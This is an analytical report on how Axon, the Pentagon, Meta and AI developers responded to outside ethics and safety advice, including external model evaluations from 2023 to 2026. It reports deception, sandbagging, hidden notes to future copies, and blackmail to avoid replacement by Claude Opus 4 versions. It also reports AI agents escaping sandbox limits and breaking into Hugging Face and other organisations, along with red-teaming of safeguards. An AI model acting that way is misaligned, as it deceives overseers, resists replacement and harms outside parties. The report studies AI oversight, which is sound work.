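In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones and robots. The board spent more than a year considering a narrow version, in which police would use the drone only where it might let them avoid firing a gun. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a pilot study. The board had also worked out safeguards in case Axon went ahead anyway. According to the Policing Project, the New York University centre that staffed the board, these included a ban on drones that fire autonomously and a requirement that police first get permission from legislators.

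On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon would develop camera-guided Taser drones to be stationed in schools and other public places. The board had never considered this use. According to NCJA, Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, had begged Smith to consult the members before going public, as Axon's own operating principles required. The announcement, reproduced by UAS Vision, acknowledged the board's earlier vote.

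Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. But they would not accept the rush, the surveillance of schools and the broken promise to consult them. Axon stopped work on the drone the same day.

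A few weeks' delay to consult the board would hardly have mattered, because Smith's announcement said that development would take several years. He had been promoting drones in schools since at least 2019, when he published a book on the subject, as Fortune (2022) reported. Friedman asked why it was "necessary to jump ahead like this", according to Balsamo, in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*. However, Smith later blamed his "passion for finding new solutions to stop mass shootings" for making the company move too fast, according to Gizmodo, which supports the view that urgency led the company to disregard the advice.

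Smith seems to have used the shooting as an occasion to pursue an idea he already liked. A majority of his advisers had just rejected a milder version, so he had good reason to expect another rejection. Urgency can explain why he didn't consult them, but not why he disagreed with them. He recognized a terrible problem but had no sense of predicament, because he believed he had the answer. Truman's officials were in a similar position over the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

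The resignations seem to have made Axon pause its armed-drone project, which the board's vote had not done, though they came amid a wider public outcry. In January 2023 the former members published their reasons for opposing the project, while Axon was promoting armed drones again at its own conference. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon had bought a maker of military drones and that the board's reports had disappeared from its website. By resigning, the members also lost their access to products that nobody else outside Axon could see.

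### Face recognition returns

Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras again. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced that up to 50 officers in the Canadian city would use the cameras from 3 December, making the service the first force in the world to try Axon's system. The watch lists held 6,341 people, plus 724 with at least one serious criminal warrant, according to Police1. Officers would not learn of a match during a shift. Staff would check the results afterwards at the station, partly to see how well the software worked in darkness and cold.

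Smith described the trial as early field research rather than a product launch. He has a point, because the board had wanted the technology to be more accurate before anyone used it, and somebody has to test whether it is. But in 2019 the board had asked Axon not to develop face matching at all, and said no city should adopt it without an open, democratic process. A former chair of the board told the Associated Press that he was concerned about the trial, according to Sentinel Colorado.

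The board had planned to reconsider the question once the software improved, but most of the people who would have done so had resigned long before 2025. Axon therefore never had to reject the advice, which it followed for about six years, and decided for itself when the conditions for a new trial had been met.

### Project Maven and the Pentagon's principles

The Pentagon asked for ethical advice after a dispute with some of the engineers it relied on. In 2017 it had started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was one of the suppliers. In spring 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and some resigned. That June Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

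Later that year the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a standing committee of executives and academics chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, to propose ethical principles for military AI. The department could not order civilian engineers to work on its systems, so it seems to have felt it had a problem before it received the advice. But the aim was partly to reassure people. Michael McQuade, who led the work, said the principles should give "clarity to the public" as well as to the people using the systems, according to *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles?* (2019).

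The board spent fifteen months consulting experts, defence leaders and the public. Its eleven-page report, *AI Principles*, proposed five principles and made twelve recommendations. ANSI (2019), the American standards body, highlighted the recommendations to invest in technical standards, training and security. On 24 February 2020 the Pentagon adopted all five principles in almost the same words (GovCIO Media, *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*). In one small change, the department undertook to minimize unintended bias instead of avoiding it.

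The principles are that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means people use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for what a system does. "Traceable" means the staff involved understand how the system works and can audit it. "Governable" means they can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. None of the principles bars a particular weapon or mission, which probably helped them get adopted. The board was also advising the department on how to do what it already planned to do, much as Bomber Command's scientists advised Harris on how to bomb.

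Adopting the principles still had some practical effect. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) became the "focal point" for putting them into practice and ran working groups across the services, according to JAIC's *A Closer Look*. In January 2023 the department revised its directive on autonomous weapons to require that any AI in them be consistent with the principles.

The principles' binding force in 2026 is doubtful. They are departmental policy, which a later Secretary of Defense can change or neglect without asking Congress. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to make contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". Suppliers under such contracts cannot impose limits beyond the law, whereas the principles were meant to set a higher standard than the law. Even if the principles formally remain in force, they now depend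 on leaders who have shown little interest in them. Rules in a statute are harder to drop, and Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, points out that most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has been part of the annual defence bill.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the annual defence bill in August 2018. Members of the administration and the chairs of congressional committees could appoint up to fifteen people, and Eric Schmidt, who also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, was its chair. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), its mandate covered the risks of military AI, its consequences for international law and the ethics of future uses. But its final report, in March 2021, focused mainly on staying ahead of China.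 The commission wanted AI in regular military operations and intelligence work, and supported autonomous weapons as long as commanders authorised their use and the use was lawful.

Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, said that lawmakers had put 19 of its recommendations into the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. The count covers one act and doesn't include the total number of recommendations, so it can't be turned into a rate like Tama's. The act usually known by that name became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, so the 19 would have come from its earlier reports. If Rigler meant the next act, which President Biden signed that December, some could have come from the final report.

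The commission kept pursuing its proposals after its final report. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* describes a plan to work with Congress, the White House and the Pentagon, particularly to get proposals into the next defence bill. That act also gave the Pentagon a kind of duty to respond. It required reports and briefings on the commission's recommendations for the Pentagon, including the funding for each related activity, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*.

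Rigler's count does not separate proposals about competition from those about safety. Her examples were almost all about building American capacity: testing recruits for computational thinking, funding civilian AI research and training personnel departments to find AI talent. Congress also provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry in 2022, and the commission had pressed for such funding in its final report. The commission does not deserve much of the credit, because a chip shortage and the industry's own lobbying were also pushing Congress to provide the money.

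The US government also adopted some of the commission's safety advice. The commission wanted the United States to affirm that only human beings could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The Biden administration stated the policy in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control. This was valuable, but relatively easy for the Americans because it confirmed what they already did. The competition proposals had richer and more numerous supporters. These two examples are consistent with the view that governments take the advice that suits them, but they are too few to show that safety proposals did worse overall.

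### Meta's promise to answer

Meta's Oversight Board reviews disputed decisions about whether to remove posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The company chose the first co-chairs, who helped it choose the other members, and it funds the board through a trust. Meta must follow the board's ruling on a particular post. The board's recommendations on the company's general rules are not binding, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, but Meta has undertaken to answer each of them publicly.

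Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by December 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). People usually quote the share it has carried out, which *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025) puts at 75 per cent of more than 300. The board's own summary, *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, words this more carefully, classing 74 per cent of 317 recommendations, or about 235, as "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does".

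That category is much broader than implementation, because it includes recommendations in progress, which may never be finished, and recommendations that describe what Meta already does, which have changed nothing. The Oversight Board (2026) says that it does the counting itself and requires Meta to prove implementation. This is a better check than taking the company's word, but it can't show what Meta would have done without the advice.

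Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 gives more detail on the recommendations the company was still tracking. The totals below are the sums of Meta's separate figures for transparency, policy and enforcement.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 21 | 24% |
| In progress | 49 | 55% |
| Long term | 17 | 19% |
| No further updates | 2 | 2% |

These 89 recommendations exclude most of those Meta had dealt with earlier, so 24 per cent is not its overall rate of implementation. The rate also depends heavily on whether work in progress counts as a success. Most of the backlog concerns policy, where 34 of 43 recommendations were still in progress.

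Some completed recommendations changed what users could see or say. In 2024 Meta adopted the board's advice to label content that AI had created or altered. After the board ruled on a protest post from Iran, Instagram posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" ("death to Khamenei") rose by 29 per cent. Events in Iran could have caused some of that rise, but the other four bodies rarely have evidence like this, which measures an effect and not just agreement with the advice.

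Meta's Oversight Board has limited access to information and a narrow remit. In October 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before the company removed them. For its first five years the board reviewed decisions about posts but not most account suspensions, which many users care about more, and for 2026 it planned only a pilot covering accounts. It does not test Meta's AI models or decide whether the company may release them.

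In May 2026 Meta committed more money to keep the board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Meta has kept its board much longer than Google did, but it can still make its largest decisions without the board. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April, when the changes had been in force for three months, the board complained that Meta had announced them hastily and departed from its regular procedure.

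## What AI developers did with outside test results and advice, 2023 to mid-2026

From 2023, several AI developers had outsiders test AI models before release, which Meta's Oversight Board does not do. These evaluators could often give a company results that its own engineers could reproduce, which presidential advisers could rarely do. The companies still chose most of the evaluators, set the terms and decided what to do about the results.

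### Who tested the models, and on what terms

In 2023 the Biden administration got leading AI companies to agree to let the government test new models before release. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, argued that the companies had been easy to persuade. Reich, a political philosopher who worked at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, had not seen the negotiations. But he pointed out that outside tests let a company say that someone else had checked its models, and might help it if someone sued after a disaster. He also worried that people would mistake the institute's tests for a certificate of safety, although they covered only a few risks.

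The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NIST, the standards agency that housed it. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024 (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). For its next major model, o3, OpenAI named three private organisations as testers as well, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, in survey answers published by Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI also hired more than 100 individual specialists, who together spoke 45 languages, to try to make GPT-4o misbehave before its launch (OECD, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*).

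The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had spent six months on GPT-4, while some of those testing o3 had less than a week. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. In six days, a company can add a safeguard in response to bad results, but it can't do much retraining without delaying the release.

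Evaluators usually tested snapshots, versions of a model saved during training, so the model they examined could differ from the one the public got. Some also received versions without the usual safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, evaluators cannot tell whether it could have carried it out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators ran their tests over a remote connection. They therefore learned little about how the company used the model internally.

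The companies also had a say in what evaluators published. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato, who worked on METR's report, listed what METR had cut, including extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on the interim report. Sato said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, which may well be true, though readers have only METR's word for it. Sato also thought such a review reasonable for a document that was not meant as formal oversight.

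All of this access was voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations before the UK institute had tested it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

While training Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive the people who run them. Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of the model so that it could catch problems Anthropic's own staff might miss.

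In tests that gave the snapshot a reason to deceive, it did so more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs it forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice. It could also do badly on purpose when it found out that a high score would get it withdrawn. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe this way, but the rate of deception was so high that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

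Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report it published with the model, reproduces this advice and gives the company's answer. Anthropic's staff had seen much the same behaviour. They traced most of it to the snapshot deferring far too readily to the standing instructions that a business gives a model before its customers use it. Early versions would even plan terrorist attacks if these instructions told them to. The staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only training dataset that contained harmful instructions of this kind. After they restored it and changed the training in several other ways, the model obeyed such harmful instructions only very rarely.

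Anthropic also criticised the tests, most of which told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost" and some of which used implausible company names such as "SocialMedia Co." These are fair points about how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, but they don't explain why the snapshot did so much worse than its predecessor. Anthropic acknowledged that the increase in the behaviour was dramatic.

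Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 without results from Apollo on the final version. It judged from its own tests of similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. The US and UK institutes also tested Opus 4 before release, but they looked at weapons, hacking and the model's ability to act on its own, so their work did not replace the missing Apollo results. Anthropic also put stricter safeguards on the model than on any earlier one, but it did so because it could not rule out that the model would help people build biological or similar weapons.

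Apollo's advice thus passed most of the stages that safety advice has to go through. Anthropic asked for it, gave Apollo some access, read the findings, made repairs and did not sell the snapshot Apollo had warned about. Outsiders could not check whether staff had used that snapshot internally, and Apollo did not check whether the repairs worked. In one of Anthropic's own tests, the final model still tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in 84 per cent of runs, although Anthropic had designed the test to leave it no other way to avoid replacement.

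Apollo's influence is also hard to judge, because Anthropic had already noticed the problem. The clearest effect was that the public learned an outsider had advised against deployment. Anthropic did not have to publish that advice. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing safety reports late or not at all.

### Repairs after government tests

The fastest repair on record followed a test by the US institute, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company fixed the flaws in one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but attacked it after release, so some users probably had the flawed version before the fix.

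The UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August 2025, trying to get past the safeguards against using ChatGPT to make biological weapons. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent in more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of these led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, or retrain the software that flags dangerous requests. OpenAI did not publish how long each repair took. It said the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger at the end.

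In this arrangement, unlike in the Opus 4 case, the people who found the weaknesses later tested the repairs. OpenAI also gave them unusually good access. It showed them its internal rules and the reasoning of its monitoring software, and switched off the system that would have banned their accounts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as OpenAI's account, describes similar work. CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the software Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them. In one case it redesigned the safeguard, because a patch would have stopped only one attack and left the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic did not say how long the repairs took, and it was still working on the most recent finding when it published.

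The evidence for these repairs comes mainly from the two companies. NIST called the improvements concrete and UK AISI welcomed the accounts, but both referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The companies also chose which cases to describe. OpenAI wrote that "some" of the British reports led to each kind of fix, which leaves unclear how many led to none.

Still, the speed of these repairs isn't surprising. An attack that works is hard to dispute, and the engineers who receive the report usually know what to change. Repairing a flaw rarely delays a launch or reduces an executive's authority. The depth-charge settings at Coastal Command were easy to change for much the same reasons. Neither company appears to have had a sense of predicament, so these cases are some evidence against the idea that recipients need one to accept advice, at least when the advice is easy to carry out.

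### The one count of recommendations

No one seems to have published a count of how often AI developers in general adopt outside recommendations, but a count exists for one review of one model.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain. Because OpenAI could not recall the model once it was released, the company first retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see how capable a malicious user might make it. METR (2025) reviewed this method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of them, but METR's table lists 8 as adopted, probably because METR counted one item as only partly met.

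| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | Others implemented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing out the model's full ability | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 |

The overall adoption rate is 47 per cent. This is close to the rate at which governments adopted the main recommendations of Tama's commissions, but the comparison means little because the scope of METR's review excluded nearly every recommendation that would have been hard to accept. OpenAI had told METR to recommend only better tests and ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and only what OpenAI could do in 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model.

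The urgent item that OpenAI met only in part was METR's request for clear criteria for classing a model as "High" risk, which OpenAI does when the model's abilities reach a certain level. OpenAI replied that it weighed many kinds of evidence together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. This item would have constrained OpenAI the most, because published thresholds would let outsiders tell if a model had crossed one and the company had released it anyway.

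OpenAI explained some of its refusals in the model's safety report, which listed three recommendations from outside reviewers that the company had not adopted. One was to stop relying on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI answered that no other test measured the same thing and that dropping it would leave a major gap. That seems right, because OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the experts' scores on the three other biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the only one of the four on which experts still scored higher than the model.

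METR had to get OpenAI's approval for its account of these events. OpenAI made METR remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. The removed passage was about how OpenAI had followed up on the request for clear criteria.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Starting in 2025, Anthropic published risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and gave METR unredacted copies to criticise. This allowed METR to comment on the company's reasoning as well as on the models.

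METR (2025) agreed with the first report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning towards harmful ends by something like instinct, without Anthropic's tests making this obvious. METR's recommendations included more tests, better tracking of incidents and filtering of the training data. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that METR's questions had exposed a misunderstanding among its staff about whether training might be teaching the models to hide harmful reasoning. This is better evidence of METR's influence than its agreement with the conclusion, since the staff had held the mistaken belief until METR asked about it. Anthropic also said that working with METR had helped speed up some changes in its practices.

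In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found some of the supporting claims weak. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual, and METR thought this could have weakened Anthropic's results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It recommended deeper study of test awareness and hidden reasoning. Anthropic revised the report, but METR still found problems with the reasoning in several places when it reviewed the new version.

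In May, METR (2026) more harshly criticized another report, in which Anthropic assessed whether a model could automate research and development and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate research completely. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of information that had emerged since, including results from its own tests.

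Anthropic told METR what it planned to change. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which takes those changes into account, no longer criticizes how the company presented its evidence. It keeps the objection about faster research and the recommendations for a better survey. Anthropic was more willing to correct a wrong number than to rework an argument, although a few weeks may have been too short for new surveys and experiments.

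Both 2026 reviews came out more than a month after Opus 4.6 was released, so they could not have affected its release. METR's reasons for agreeing included the uneventful weeks since the release, which a reviewer consulted before the launch could not have cited. Outside review of these reports was also not guaranteed. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust overseeing Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

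Charnock and colleagues report that a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 on the first embedded assessment of an AI developer, and found several weaknesses, previously unknown to the company, in its monitoring of its own AI agents.

### The well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI also sought advice about its products from an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which it announced on 14 October 2025. The council's eight members specialised in subjects such as mental health and children's use of technology. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The council had no chance to give formal advice on the plan before he announced it.

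OpenAI postponed this "adult mode" into 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the council's members had unanimously opposed it at a meeting in January. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. According to the newspaper, OpenAI's software for estimating users' ages had at one point misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The company had nevertheless kept preparing for the launch. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely.

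OpenAI eventually dropped the plan, as the council wanted, but the council may not have been the reason. The company was cutting back on side projects to concentrate on its main products, and some employees and investors reportedly disliked the plan too. The age checks were also a practical obstacle. OpenAI did not drop the plan in January, which suggests that the meeting that month was not decisive.

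### Faults and release decisions

The record suggests that developers repair specific faults more readily than they change their minds about a release. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day, but it took more than two months to shelve adult mode and had several reasons besides the outside advice. When Apollo warned against deploying Opus 4, Anthropic responded by repairing the model's faults, then deployed it without asking Apollo again.

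Anthropic's choice is defensible, because Apollo's advice applied to one snapshot of the model and a company that fixes a dangerous product has a good reason to sell it. But advice against release has no lasting force when the developer alone decides whether the model has changed enough for the advice to no longer apply. Axon did much the same with face recognition.

The comparison is also uneven because developers routinely asked outsiders to find faults but rarely asked them whether to release a model. There are therefore dozens of known repairs but only a couple of pieces of advice about deployment. Evaluators may also have learned to offer only what companies could use, since anyone who wants to be invited to test the next model has a reason to report flaws without advising on its release. If so, developers have rejected little advice against releasing models partly because few people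 gave it.

Repairs are also easier for outsiders to see. If an evaluator's doubts led a company to delay a model by a month or abandon it, outsiders would probably not hear about it.

### Why companies limit access, and the case for audits

Charnock and colleagues list concerns that developers may have about giving evaluators more access. Evaluators may see trade secrets, sometimes by accident. They may also uncover misconduct that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to lawsuits. Assessments take staff time on both sides, which can slow other work.

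The concern about secrets is serious because a competitor or a foreign government would pay a great deal for a leading model. Rules about who may enter and what they may take away can reduce that risk but probably not remove it. The concern about reputation is different because the public most needs outside scrutiny when it would embarrass the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a paper by more than 40 researchers, argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Most outsiders work only from public information and public products. Those with more access usually get it through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can strongly influence when they test, what they examine and what they publish. As a result, readers often can't tell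 whether an unfavourable finding was softened or withheld. METR's notes about its agreements with OpenAI support this diagnosis, at least for the contracts METR has described.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, where they place the best existing practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Nobody yet knows how to reach the third level, or the fourth, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

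Brundage, whose organisation promotes auditing, wrote the proposal with a group that includes staff of METR and Apollo, so some of them would gain work and influence from it. They recognise the danger of auditors depending on the companies they examine, and suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and answer to a body that could take away their accreditation. They also want companies to be able to correct factual errors before publication without influencing the conclusions.

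An audit of this kind would give outsiders more evidence about whether a developer had made the fixes it claimed. Under the proposal, the auditors would have no vote on the release. They would report to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators, who would decide what to do.

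## Embedded evaluators after the incidents of July 2026

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that auditors examine how AI developers use models internally. The danger they had in mind was still largely hypothetical, but by the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both found that models in their own tests had broken into other organisations' computers.

### The break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got around the restrictions on their internet access and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

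Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to do embedded work, so it had an interest in making this argument, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

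### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the attack, two from METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Charnock and colleagues count this as the second embedded assessment of an AI developer, meaning an evaluation in which outsiders work inside the company with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. METR took no payment for the work.

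Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators initially had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

METR published the results on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

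Even if the three people had done nothing but read for six eight-hour days, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the conclusion about motive, which depends on interpreting what the agents wrote.

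OpenAI made its best-known changes before METR published its report on 26 August. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

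The published findings can't have caused the pause, though the investigators may have told OpenAI earlier what they were finding. It is hard to attribute any of OpenAI's safety measures to the report. The investigation may have had more effect on access, since OpenAI later worked with METR on a stress test of the software that monitors its agents.

### The September promises

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress in AI. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who could check whether a developer was following its stated safety practices. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

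Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators keep editorial control. No AI developer owns or governs them, they do no other significant business with the developer, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
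- A developer brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The developer may redact only to protect a few interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
- The developer does not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, for example by suing, and the evaluators' funding survives such conclusions.
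- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. The main exception is customers' data.

The signers included staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which all later worked with the two companies. These organizations stood to gain from a rush of embedded work, but the first condition would also have stopped them from selling other services to the same companies.

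### What the companies agreed to

Agreeing on the details was harder. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. An evaluator may need the information a developer considers most valuable in order to judge a risk. A later Reuters report, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, cites a source who said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

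Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September and an agreement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models). The first table compares the terms under which the evaluators work. Dashes mark terms that remain unclear.

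| Arrangement | Length | Access | Contact with staff | Payment | Approval of personnel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Staff may share information as with a colleague | – | – |
| Anthropic and Accenture | – | More limited than METR's, as of October | – | Anthropic pays | – |
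| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | – | – |
| OpenAI and METR | – | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – | – |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests | Researchers OpenAI approves | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | OpenAI approves each person |
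| OpenAI and Goodfire | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | – | – | – |

The second table covers what the evaluators may do with their findings.

| Arrangement | Redaction | Publication | Escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may dispute cuts publicly | Anthropic has no veto | – |
| Anthropic and Accenture | – | Fewer rights than METR, as of October | – |
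| OpenAI and Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports that explain their own limits | – |
| OpenAI and METR | Confidential information | Allowed after redaction | – |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Non-public information; Transluce may say if cuts affected its conclusions | One report, on released models only | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee |
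| OpenAI and Goodfire | Confidential information | Findings as the work goes on, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | – |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the letter's conditions. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they work separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because the evaluators may also work for competitors, but says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter.

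METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has three levels of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, has the lowest level, at which evaluators need the company's approval to publish.

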